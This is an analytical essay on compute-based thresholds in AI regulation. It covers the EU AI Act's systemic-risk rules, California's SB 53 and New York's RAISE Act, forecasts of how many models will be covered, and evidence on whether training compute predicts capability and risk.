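The best argument for measuring inference is that training compute now leaves out a large and growing part of what makes a model capable. A developer can stay below a training threshold and improve performance by using more compute at run time. Ord thought in early 2025 that OpenAI's deep research tool might already perform better than a system pre-trained with 10^26 operations, although it was below that limit. Use has also grown quickly. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that the company, which passes customers' requests to many developers' models, handled 5.4 trillion tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 250 trillion in the last full week of November 2026. Agents' share of the tokens rose from 19 to 79 per cent. Ansari adds that many countries have no frontier training within their borders, so they can regulate only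 the use of models there.

The first argument against measuring inference compute is that it is only weakly linked to harm. Most inference is ordinary work, and a threshold low enough to catch a dangerous request would also catch millions of harmless ones. Many of OpenRouter's additional tokens come from agents rereading their own work, so a 46-fold rise in tokens doesn't imply a 46-fold rise in useful activity, let alone in risk.

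Any fixed threshold would also become outdated quickly. Better caching or a smaller model can reduce the number of operations needed to produce an answer without making the answer worse, and a company may change both its caching and its models several times a year. A regulator would have to keep revising the threshold or accept that it meant something different each year.

Privacy is the most serious objection to monitoring individual requests. Ansari compares such monitoring to communications surveillance and considers it unsettled whether privacy law, including the EU's, would allow enough of it for effective enforcement. The objection is much weaker when providers report only totals. Without revealing what any customer asked, a provider could report each model's monthly token count, with cached tokens listed separately, and the computation it allowed per task when it tested the model.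 Officials could then see whether customers can buy much more reasoning than the developer tested.

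## How training compute sets legal thresholds

Lawmakers have mostly based their thresholds on training compute rather than inference compute, so a developer's estimate of its training compute has direct legal consequences. A provider that expects to exceed the EU's systemic-risk threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks. California and New York apply their heaviest duties only to companies with large revenues.

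### The two EU figures

The EU's lower figure, 10^23 FLOP for a general-purpose model, comes from the European Commission's guidelines rather than the AI Act itself. The Act defines these models by the range of tasks they can competently perform, which gives a company no quick way to check its own model. The Commission therefore added an indicative test, under which a model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than this much compute and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

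The threshold of 10^23 operations is based on a recital in the Act, under which models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data count as general. By the short formula (six operations per parameter per token), a billion-parameter model reaches 10^23 operations after about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission first proposed 10^22 but raised the figure because its examples below 10^23 were research models from academic groups and non-profits, which it considered unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover.

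The Commission's examples show that the test can be wrong in both directions. A model trained with 10^24 operations only to transcribe speech passes the test but is not general-purpose, because it does only one job. A model trained with fewer than 10^23 operations fails the test but is still general-purpose if it can competently do many different things. A chess model trained with 10^24 operations also fails, because it produces neither language nor pictures. For an ordinary chatbot, though, the test will nearly always classify it correctly.

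Providers of general-purpose models have to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission exempts free and open-source models from some of these requirements, but not from the copyright policy or the summary.

The EU AI Act itself sets the higher threshold, 10^25 FLOP. According to the European Commission's page *Article 51*, a general-purpose model trained with more compute than this is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It is then classed as a systemic-risk model. Its provider must also test it, including with adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against theft. These duties apply to open-source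 models too.

Crossing the 10^25 threshold also removes an exemption for models that a company uses only internally. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes this exemption as covering models used in purely internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, but it excludes systemic-risk models.

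### When the two weeks begin

If a company plans to train a dense language model with 120 billion parameters on 16 trillion tokens, the short formula gives 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. According to the European Commission's page *Article 52*, the company must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the condition "or it becomes known that it will be met".

The second half of that phrase matters most, because a company usually knows before training starts whether it will exceed the limit. Under the Commission's guidelines, providers should estimate the total compute before the large pre-training run and notify the Commission then if the estimate exceeds the limit. The company in the example therefore cannot wait until training reaches 10^25 operations.

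Erben and colleagues try to identify when a company knows how much compute a training run will use. Three to twelve months before training, the company knows roughly how many chips it will have but may still change the design. Trial runs on small models, two to six weeks before the start, give a much better estimate. They recommend using the point at which the company commits its chips and fixes the configuration, which they place a few days to two weeks before training in one passage and three to four weeks before in another.

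The difference affects how much warning the Commission gets. If the company commits its chips on 1 March and begins training on 8 March, it has until 15 March to notify, so the Commission may not hear of the model until a week into training. With a month between commitment and training, the Commission would have at least two weeks' notice. In either case, officials learn little about the model's risks because it does not yet exist. Erben and colleagues therefore propose that providers report again when training ends and once more when they finalise the model.

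The rule works less well when a company keeps training the same model indefinitely. If a model has used 8 × 10^24 operations and its developer adds 2 × 10^23 a month, it will reach the limit in ten months, and the developer could calculate this on the first day. The guidelines require notification once a provider can reasonably foresee that it is reasonably likely to reach the limit, so the date when the duty begins is open to dispute. Erben and colleagues suggest that the duty should begin when a provider commits to training that it expects to cross the limit within a period set by the regulator.

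### Contesting the presumption

A provider can argue in the notification itself that its model is an exception. It can argue either that the model will not match the most advanced models, or that it will match them but poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics.

The company with the 1.2 × 10^25 model would probably choose the first. The Commission considers how far a model exceeds the limit, and this one exceeds it by a fifth. Since the company has no finished model to test, it would add forecasts of benchmark scores, and ideally details of the architecture, data and expected tool use. The company bears the burden of proof, and the Commission will look for arguments "manifestly calling into question" the presumption.

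The Commission treats "high-impact capabilities" as a level that rises over time, because the definition refers to the most advanced models, and those keep improving. A provider whose model was trained with just over 10^25 floating-point operations therefore has a better case each year that the model lacks these capabilities, although the threshold in the law stays the same.

Under the second argument, a provider cannot avoid the classification by promising safeguards such as filtering dangerous answers, because the Commission considers the risk still present and treats the filter as one of the measures the provider must take anyway.

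The duties still apply while a company contests the presumption. If it notifies the Commission in March and the Commission accepts its arguments in June, the duties apply for those three months and end when the company hears of the decision. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties continue. Before a rejection, the company receives a draft of the decision, may respond to it and can see its file. Even after an acceptance, the company has to notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model later.

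### Designation without the number

To designate a model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations as a systemic-risk model, the Commission must find that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent expert advisers. An annex to the Act lists what the Commission should consider, including the number of parameters, the quality and size of the dataset, benchmark results and the number of users. A model is presumed to have a high market impact if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

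The Commission can also designate unreported models above the limit. The provider's duties then date from when the model met the condition, which may be months before the provider learns of the decision. If the model is instead designated on the annex's criteria, the duties begin only when the provider learns of the decision. A company that estimated 9 × 10^24 operations but used 1.1 × 10^25 could therefore discover that it had been breaking the law for some time, even though its estimate was within the 30 per cent margin. The Commission can fine the company only if it acted intentionally or negligently, so a careful record of the estimate would be its best defence.

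Six months after a model is designated under the annex's criteria, its provider can request a reassessment if it has new reasons. If the request is refused, the provider can try again six months later. The Act gives no such express right to a provider whose model crossed the compute threshold and has since fallen behind its competitors. This is hard to justify, because the presumption will most often become outdated for those models.

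The Commission must also publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers have had these duties since 2 August 2025. The Commission could not penalise them until its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the EU market before August 2025. One such model is Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained using 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

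The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes a gradual approach. The AI Office starts with "technical compliance dialogues", in which it asks a provider about its practices and suggests improvements. It had already held such talks during the first year. If the talks fail, the Office can demand information, get access to the model to run its own tests and require the provider to reduce a risk. It can also fine the provider, or ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

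According to the European Commission's page *Article 101*, the maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. The maximum is €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million, so a start-up with a turnover of €30 million could in theory be fined half its annual turnover.

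The AI Office has only 36 people in its evaluation unit for this work, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. It can bring in outside experts, and Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* reports that the Commission has consulted on how to select them and on the procedure before a fine. Companies that build products on these models can also report problems through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

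### President Biden's limits

Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first American threshold, at 10^26 operations. It covered models that companies planned to train as well as those they were already training. Companies had to tell the Commerce Department how they protected the model's weights and report the results of red-team tests. The order directed the department to replace this provisional threshold with its own technical conditions.

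For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the limit was 10^23 operations. These models are usually much smaller than chatbots, and officials feared that some could help to design pathogens. Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute released in February 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion DNA letters. The short formula gives about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, which is 22 times the biological limit and about a fiftieth of the general one.

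By then no reporting requirement was in force, because President Trump had revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department finished a rule that would have required quarterly reports. The federal designation created in June 2026 depends on a model's cyber capabilities rather than on the number of operations used to train it.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including those the developer uses for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. The law does not mention synthetic data. The EU counts the compute used to generate such data if the data is private, so a developer may need to calculate two totals for the same model.

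Every developer of a frontier model must publish a transparency report when it releases the model. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. A developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and send summaries of its assessments to the state. These developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

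The revenue test exempts young companies from the heavier paperwork, but having few customers does not make a developer's model safer. A well-funded start-up that trained a model with 5 × 10^26 operations before selling anything would not have to publish a framework. An established company that trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations would have no duties under the law.

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, whose second test was instead whether a model's computation cost more than $100 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with legislators to amend it. The amended version uses California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours and can face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for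 later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them.

The federal government has tried to remove such state laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told advisers to draft a federal law that would override them. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but Congress can override one by passing a federal law, and a court can strike one down if it conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. Until one of those things happens, developers have to plan for the state limits.

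| Regime | Training compute | Other condition | Main consequences | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, indicative test | Over 10^23 | Generates language, or pictures or video from text | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | Duties since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU, Article 51 | Over 10^25 | General-purpose model | Notification, testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Same dates |
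| US Executive Order 14110 | Over 10^26, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | None | Reports to the Commerce Department | Revoked January 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million for the heaviest duties | Transparency and incident reports; risk framework for large developers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million | Risk framework, incident reports | Takes effect January 2027 |

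The company with the 1.2 × 10^25 model would have to notify the Commission, but neither state's law would apply to it unless it trained a model with more than eight times as much computation.

### How many models pass the limits

A fixed limit covers more models every year because developers keep using more compute to train them. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models such limits will cover. The table gives the middle forecast for the end of each year, with the 90 per cent range in brackets.

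| End of year | Models over 10^25 | Models over 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

They start with the world's total AI computation and assume it grows about 4.1-fold a year. That figure averages a detailed forecast of 3.4 and a historical rate of 6.3, with three times as much weight on the forecast, a choice they describe as subjective. They assign 40 per cent of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent after that. They then divide this amount among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, about 90 per cent went to models within a factor of ten of the largest.

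The number of large runs that fit within a year's training compute depends heavily on the share the largest run takes. If the largest run takes 20 per cent, a run a third as large takes about 7 per cent, and 90 per cent of the year's compute is enough for 13 or 14 runs of that size. If the largest run takes only 5 per cent, the same 90 per cent is enough for more than 50 runs a third as large. Kumar and Manning varied this share between roughly 5 and 50 per cent over 1,000 simulations, which accounts for much of the width of their ranges.

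The method was tested on 2020 to 2023, and the actual counts fell within the 90 per cent ranges every time. The paper calls this considerable evidence for the forecast, but it is weaker than that because the proportions used in the method came from those same years.

Epoch AI's count from April 2025 is a fairer test of the forecast. It included about 30 models above 10^25 and two above 10^26. Six of the 30 had appeared in the previous two months. At three a month, the total above 10^25 would have reached about 55 by the end of 2025, which is higher than the middle forecast of 45 but within the range. The forecast also tends to be low because its data cover only notable models, such as those that are widely cited or used.

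EU officials could still have fewer models to supervise, because some developers never offer their models in Europe and one provider may successfully contest the presumption for several models. If the middle forecast for 2026 is right and half of those models are on the EU market, the AI Office's evaluation unit has about one staff member per model. Erben and colleagues' own projection, for dates between August 2025 and August 2026, has ranges that run from 25 to 2,007 models, which is too wide for planning a budget.

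### Who can change a limit, and how

The European Commission can change the 10^25 limit without a new law. Article 51 requires it to amend the thresholds by delegated act, a type of secondary legislation, when they need updating to reflect the state of the art. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then normally have three months to object. The Commission can change the 10^23 test even more easily, by revising its guidelines.

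In California, only the legislature can change the threshold. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a large frontier developer. It must consider the thresholds used elsewhere, how simple the test is, whether outsiders can verify it, and whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply. New York's new office will issue annual reports.

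Erben and colleagues advise the EU to raise its threshold to 10^26 and review it twice a year. They would use the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and they believe that 10^25 already covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk. In their main text, they lean towards continuous assessment by a permanent expert body, which could react faster than a review every six months. The regulator could publish the range in which it expects to set future thresholds, so that companies aren't surprised in the middle of a training run.

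Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that the French and German governments had also pushed for a higher limit, to reduce the burden on their own companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who often warns of severe risks from AI, supported a revision as well, so the dispute was not only between industry and its critics. The Commission planned to brief the member states in September 2025.

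An internal European Commission note from early 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi (2026) found in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to an update. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date, shows that the Parliament and the Council amended the Act that May, chiefly to deal with problems such as missing standards. They did not change Article 51, and the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25.

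Whether the threshold should rise depends on its purpose. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capabilities with less computation, so a regulator who wants to cover every model above a fixed level of danger must lower the threshold over time, while one who wants to cover only the most advanced models must raise it. The AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities refers to the most advanced models, so the legal case for raising the threshold to 10^26 is stronger than the case against it.

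Raising the limit tenfold, from 10^25 to 10^26, would release models such as Llama 3.1 405B from the presumption, although the Commission could still designate them individually. In Kumar and Manning's middle forecast, 81 models exceed 10^26 by the end of 2028, slightly more than exceed 10^25 at the end of 2026. The higher limit would therefore give the Commission about two years before it again had as many models to oversee.

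### Limits tied to the largest training run

Lawmakers could avoid these repeated revisions by defining the limit relative to the largest known training run. In a version Kumar and Manning describe, the regulator looks at the largest existing model every three months, and the rules then apply to any new model trained with at least a tenth as much computation. If the largest run took 5 × 10^26 operations, the limit for the next three months would be 5 × 10^25.

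The number of new models covered each year would stay about the same, so a regulator could plan its staff. The middle forecast is 14 to 16 a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90 per cent range of 6 to 35. The actual numbers for 2020 to 2023 were 7, 19, 16 and 11. The forecast is stable mostly because Kumar and Manning assume that developers will keep dividing computation between large and small models in the same proportions. If they do, the number of models close in size to the largest cannot change much, however fast total computation grows.

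A relative limit makes planning harder for developers, because a company's duties would depend on what its competitors do. In the example, a planned run of 6 × 10^25 operations would be above the limit. If a rival released a model trained with 10^27 operations shortly before the next quarter, the limit would rise to 10^26 and the planned run would fall below it. The company would also have to know the size of the rival's run, and many developers keep that figure secret. Erben and colleagues add that a leading developer could time its disclosures to move the limit in its favour.

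A relative limit also exempts a model from the rules when someone else builds a bigger one, even though the first model is as capable as before. That makes sense if the danger comes mainly from capabilities nobody has seen yet, since society may have learned to cope with older ones, but much less sense if the model can help someone make a biological weapon. A legislator could apply the relative limit only to new models and keep the duties for those already covered, but then the regulator's workload would grow again.

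## How well training compute predicts capability and risk

Limits on training compute, whether fixed or relative, are based on the assumption that a model trained with more compute is more dangerous. For that to be true, extra compute has to make a model more capable in general, a more capable model has to have more of the particular abilities that worry governments, and those abilities have to lead to harm. The evidence is good for the first step, mixed for the second and thin for the third.

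### From compute to general performance

Developers judge how well a language model has learned from text using its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. If a model typically gives the correct token a probability of one in eight, its loss is the natural logarithm of 8, or about 2.1. If the probability is one in six, the loss is about 1.8. Loss tends to fall steadily as training compute rises, a pattern researchers call a scaling law.

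The broadest historical evidence comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Anson Ho and colleagues compared 231 language models. Models with larger training runs clearly had lower losses, but they also differed in design and data because the researchers collected published results instead of training the models themselves.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked at test scores instead of loss. They used the scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. They estimated each model's compute with the short formula and separated its effect from those of the release date and the developer. By their estimate, a model that scored 50 per cent would score about 69 per cent with ten times as much compute.

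Compute explained only 32 per cent of the variation in scores across all the models. It accounted for 77 per cent of the top model's estimated performance in the first part of the period and 88 per cent in the last. The first percentage measures something different from the other two, but together they suggest that compute predicts performance better for the most advanced models than for the rest.

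Even so, two models with the same training compute can differ widely in capability. After allowing for developer and release date, Mertens and colleagues found that a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile. They estimate that this is roughly the difference between scoring 35 and 65 per cent.

### From general performance to particular abilities

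A model's average score across many tasks is easier to predict than its score on a single task. In a 2024 study cited by Erben and colleagues, David Owen used smaller models to forecast the scores of models trained with ten times as much compute. The forecasts were off by an average of about 6 percentage points for a collection of tasks and about 18 points for single tasks. Averaging many tasks cancels out some of the errors. But a security agency is less interested in the average score than in whether the model can break into a network.

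Some abilities also seem to appear suddenly. Suppose a hacking exercise has 20 steps and the model must get every one right. If its success rate per step rises from 80 to 90 per cent, its chance of finishing rises from about 1 to 12 per cent. At 98 per cent per step, the chance is 67 per cent. The underlying skill improves gradually, but an evaluator who records only completed exercises sees almost no successes and then a jump. Heim and Leonie Koessler point out that a smoother measure could help forecast such jumps, but choosing the right one is difficult.

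Training techniques can also raise one skill without much extra compute, as the 2023 experiment with synthetic mathematics problems showed. According to Erben and colleagues, developers once needed models with about 34 billion parameters to score 80 per cent on that experiment's test, but a model with only 125 million parameters scored 63 per cent using similar techniques. Such small models seem to lack the flexibility to reason well across many subjects, so these results cast more doubt on using compute to predict a narrow skill than on using it to predict general ability.

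Abilities do tend to rise together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale with this formula:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent.

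They then checked whether C also predicted the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by the time a person needs for the task. They fitted the relationship on about 60 per cent of the models with this data and tested it on the rest. C accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of task length, compared with a median of 62 per cent for single benchmarks. But Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a programming test and worse on one that uses images. Ho, Denain and colleagues regard this as weak evidence that developers specialise, and a count of operations would not reveal such specialisation.

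### From abilities to harm

The link between capability and risk has been measured much less well than the link between compute and capability. Heim and Koessler argue that a more capable model can do more damage if misused, and that more people will rely on it, so its failures matter more. They also name factors that have nothing to do with the model: how many people want to misuse it, whether it helps defenders more than attackers, and how well society can cope with an attack. A model that finds software flaws may reduce the danger if the software's owners use it first. A more capable model may also make fewer mistakes, and they say there isn't enough data to show which effect is larger.

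Each weak step weakens the whole prediction. Suppose the correlations were 0.9 between compute and general performance, 0.7 between performance and a dangerous ability, and 0.5 between that ability and harm. If the errors at each step were unrelated, the correlation between compute and harm would be 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5, or about 0.32, and compute would explain only about a tenth of the variation in harm. These figures are invented, but even generous ones would make compute a fairly poor predictor of harm.

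### What 10^25 operations can buy

The link between compute and capability also changes over time, because researchers keep finding better designs, training methods and data. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, which makes training about 2.8 times as efficient each year. The estimate is very uncertain. Combining the paper's ten best statistical models gives a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 17.6 months for the halving time.

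Newer figures are similar. Mertens and colleagues found that techniques shared across the industry made training 7.5 times as efficient between their first and last periods, a gain of about 3.5 times a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six times a year and notes that experts disagree about how long this can last. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds that existing estimates differ by a factor of ten.

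Part of the disagreement may come from the size of the models. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), an earlier estimate put the gain over a decade at 22,000-fold, but for models trained with only 10^16 operations it may have been about 20-fold. Most of the gain measured at larger scales came from replacing older networks called LSTMs with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If progress depends on a few such discoveries, a yearly average is a poor forecast of the next few years.

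If efficiency triples every year from 2024, a training run at the EU's limit of 10^25 operations in 2027 would match a 2024 run that used 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times as many operations. The table gives the same calculation for the slowest and fastest rates in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Its last column uses the relationship between compute and test scores that Mertens and colleagues found.

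| Yearly efficiency gain | 2024 compute that 10^25 operations would match in 2027 | Operations needed in 2027 to match a 10^25 model from 2024 | Score at 10^25 in 2027, if it was 50% in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 67% |
| 3 times | 2.7 × 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 76% |
| 6 times | 2.2 × 10^27 | 4.6 × 10^22 | 86% |

At the fastest rate, a developer could match a 2024 systemic-risk model with less than half of the 10^23 operations that the European Commission uses as an indicator of a general-purpose model. This assumes equal gains at every scale, which is probably wrong.

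The compute needed to reach a low level of capability has already fallen sharply. In January 2023, the smallest model from a major developer to score 15 per cent on MMLU-Pro, after an adjustment for guessing, used about 1.3 × 10^23 operations. Within about two years, a model from a major developer reached that score with a fiftieth as much. Mertens and colleagues put the reduction at nearly 8,000-fold if small developers are included. But their compute figures leave out the training of any larger "teacher" model, and 15 per cent is a low score, so a regulator shouldn't expect the compute needed for frontier abilities to fall at that rate.

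Heim and Koessler treat the rate of efficiency improvements as an upper limit on how fast a threshold might need to fall. If society gets better at dealing with a particular ability, a regulator may not need to keep lowering the threshold to cover ever smaller models that have it.

### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They defend using it because a regulator needs some way to choose which models to examine. Developers know the compute before training begins, whereas evaluators need at least a partly trained model. A cloud company can also see how many chips a customer used, and for how long, without seeing the model's design or data.

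Most small developers can't afford enough compute to reach the limit. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting chips for a run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million, assuming a low rental price and leaving out staff and experiments. The computation a dollar buys has doubled roughly every two years, so a fixed limit gradually comes to cover smaller companies.

One paper compares training compute with ten other measures, including loss, number of users and estimates of risk. It rates compute as only moderately correlated with risk, but easy to measure, hard to manipulate and possible to verify, and estimates of risk as the best correlated but very hard to make. The ranking is the paper's own first attempt, and anyone who gave more weight to correlation with risk would rank the measures differently.

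Other regulators, such as the US Environmental Protection Agency, work in a similar way. The agency begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether contaminants exceed a certain concentration, and investigates fully only if they do. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) adds that requiring a company only to register its model does little harm, because the worst outcome is usually unnecessary paperwork. It is more cautious about rules that restrict what a company may release.

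### Objections and replies

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that the thresholds are shortsighted and likely to fail. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) makes much the same case to policymakers. Hooker worked at Cohere at the time, and the company has a commercial interest in the rules because it sells its own models, but that doesn't make the arguments wrong.

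Hooker objects that neither the EU nor the US government justified the compute threshold it chose. Larger models produce more toxic text and memorise more private data, but this happens far below 10^25 operations. Cohere adds that risk depends on the training data, the safety work and how people use the model. Heim and Koessler reply that rules on discrimination, privacy and copyright should apply regardless of a model's compute, and that a threshold should only select models for closer study. This is a good argument for a duty to notify, but a weaker one for the EU's limit, because that limit also brings duties to reduce risks and protect the model. Heim and Koessler suggest that codes of practice could make those measures depend on test results.

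Hooker's most striking evidence is that some small models outperform much larger ones. Llama 3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than 22 times as many parameters. The difference in training compute is smaller. Llama 3 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion, so by the short formula Falcon used only about five times as many operations. Falcon was also the older model. Heim and Koessler can therefore reply that, with the methods available at any one time, a developer who uses less compute will generally get a worse model. This rebuts the claim that compute is irrelevant, but a fixed limit is still a problem because an efficient new model can stay below it and outperform older models above it.

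The objection that models can improve after pre-training has become stronger since 2024. Hooker and Cohere pointed to gains from fine-tuning, better prompts and the use of software tools. Heim and Koessler cited estimates that such improvements can be worth 5 to 20 times as much training compute. They suggested setting the threshold about ten times lower to allow for future improvements, though this would not cover a twentyfold gain. They did not expect any small model to leap several generations ahead. A year later, Erben and colleagues, including Heim, wrote that the correlation between pre-training compute and capability had weakened, and that they would probably not have predicted the shift towards post-training. Longer reasoning at run time is a further problem, and Ord thinks it could make the whole approach of using training compute thresholds unworkable.

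Hooker also argues that researchers are bad at predicting which abilities will appear at which scale, so nobody can know where to set a compute limit. Evidence on single tasks supports this. But not knowing in advance what unusually large models can do is also a reason to examine them. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* defends compute as perhaps the only workable proxy for risk until governments can evaluate risks well. Governments now test some models themselves, which weakens that argument for basing final decisions on compute, but officials still need a way to choose which models to test.

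### What other measures would cost

After vetoing an AI bill in 2024, California's governor asked a group of academics for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), recommends that legislators start with the purpose of a rule and choose a measure that fits it. They should then check when the measure becomes known, how easily people can agree on its value, and whether outsiders can verify it. An earlier New York rule on AI shows why verification matters, because companies decided for themselves whether it covered them and few complied.

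Bommasani and colleagues advise against relying on compute alone and against using standard measures of company size. Anthropic and OpenAI had few employees relative to their influence, and DeepSeek showed that a small company can build an important model. A threshold based on staff numbers could miss such developers and include a large bank that was only trying out AI. Company size is easy to measure because firms already keep the records, and it makes sense as a measure if the purpose is to spare start-ups paperwork. Spending on a model is more directly related to AI development, but developers pay different prices for chips and would have to agree on which costs count.

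Reach, the number of people and businesses that use a model, indicates how many would be harmed if the model failed. The EU already uses it to regulate online platforms, with a threshold of 45 million monthly users. A company that runs its own service can easily count accounts. If anyone can download the model, the developer may not know who uses it, and a regulator would need market surveys. Reach also can't be measured until after release, and it is a poor guide to the risk from a criminal who needs just one copy. The Joint Research Centre has commissioned a separate study on using reach as a sign of systemic risk.

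Capability scores come closest to the EU's legal test, which is whether a model matches the most advanced ones. The centre has also commissioned a proposal for identifying such "high-impact capabilities", and the scale from Ho, Denain and colleagues shows how a comparison might work. On that scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 points a year, so a limit set 0.2 points below the leader would cover models up to about four months behind. In late 2025, GPT-5 led their published list with 2.65. The limit would have covered OpenAI's o4-mini, a smaller and cheaper model that scored 2.47, but not GPT-4.5, which scored 2.09 despite using far more compute than most models.

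Calculating a model's place on the scale takes seconds once someone has run at least four benchmarks on it. These tests cost far less than training, but they come too late to influence how the developer trains the model. A developer could also deliberately make its model score badly. A general score may miss a model that is dangerous in only one area, so a regulator would still need specific tests for hacking or biological weapons.

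*A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi et al., 2025) proposes using capabilities to determine whether a model is general-purpose. Evaluators would test four areas: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. They would rate how demanding each question is and compare the model's performance with people's. This takes much more work than checking whether training used 10^23 operations, but it follows the legal definition of a general-purpose model more closely.

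They set no pass mark and show that the method of combining scores matters. Suppose a model scores 0.9 in three areas and 0.1 in the fourth. Its ordinary average is 0.70, its geometric mean is 0.52, and its harmonic mean, which is the most sensitive to low scores, is 0.30. With a pass mark of 0.6, the model would qualify as general-purpose only under the ordinary average.

| Measure | When it is known | Work needed | What it can miss |
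|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | A calculation from the planned chips or design | Efficient models and later improvements |
| Company size | Before training | Checking existing records | Small firms with powerful models |
| Spending | Roughly, before training | Agreeing on costs and auditing them | Developers who train cheaply |
| Capability scores | During or after training | Running benchmarks; for some tests, comparing with people | Untested abilities and deliberate poor results |
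| Reach | After release | Counting accounts or surveying the market | Harm before release or by a few users |

### Combining the tests

Hooker would replace the single compute threshold with an index of several risk measures, and adjust the cutoff according to the models released each year. If the rule covered the top 5 per cent of models and developers released 200 in a year, it would apply to ten. An index is harder to manipulate than one measure, but someone has to decide how to weight each measure, and a company may not learn until late whether the rule covers it.

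Heim and Koessler also considered effective compute, which adjusts the number of operations for improvements in efficiency. It would correct for the changes in the calculation above, but the adjustment depends on which test the regulator chooses, and checking it could require a company to reveal its methods. They advised against using it in regulation for now and preferred to combine unadjusted compute with capability tests, to find the most capable models, or with user numbers, to find the most widely used.

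If a law covers only models that exceed both a compute limit and a capability limit, the regulator has fewer models to examine but misses capable models trained efficiently enough to stay below the compute limit. If exceeding either limit is enough, the law covers those models too, but the regulator has to test more models.

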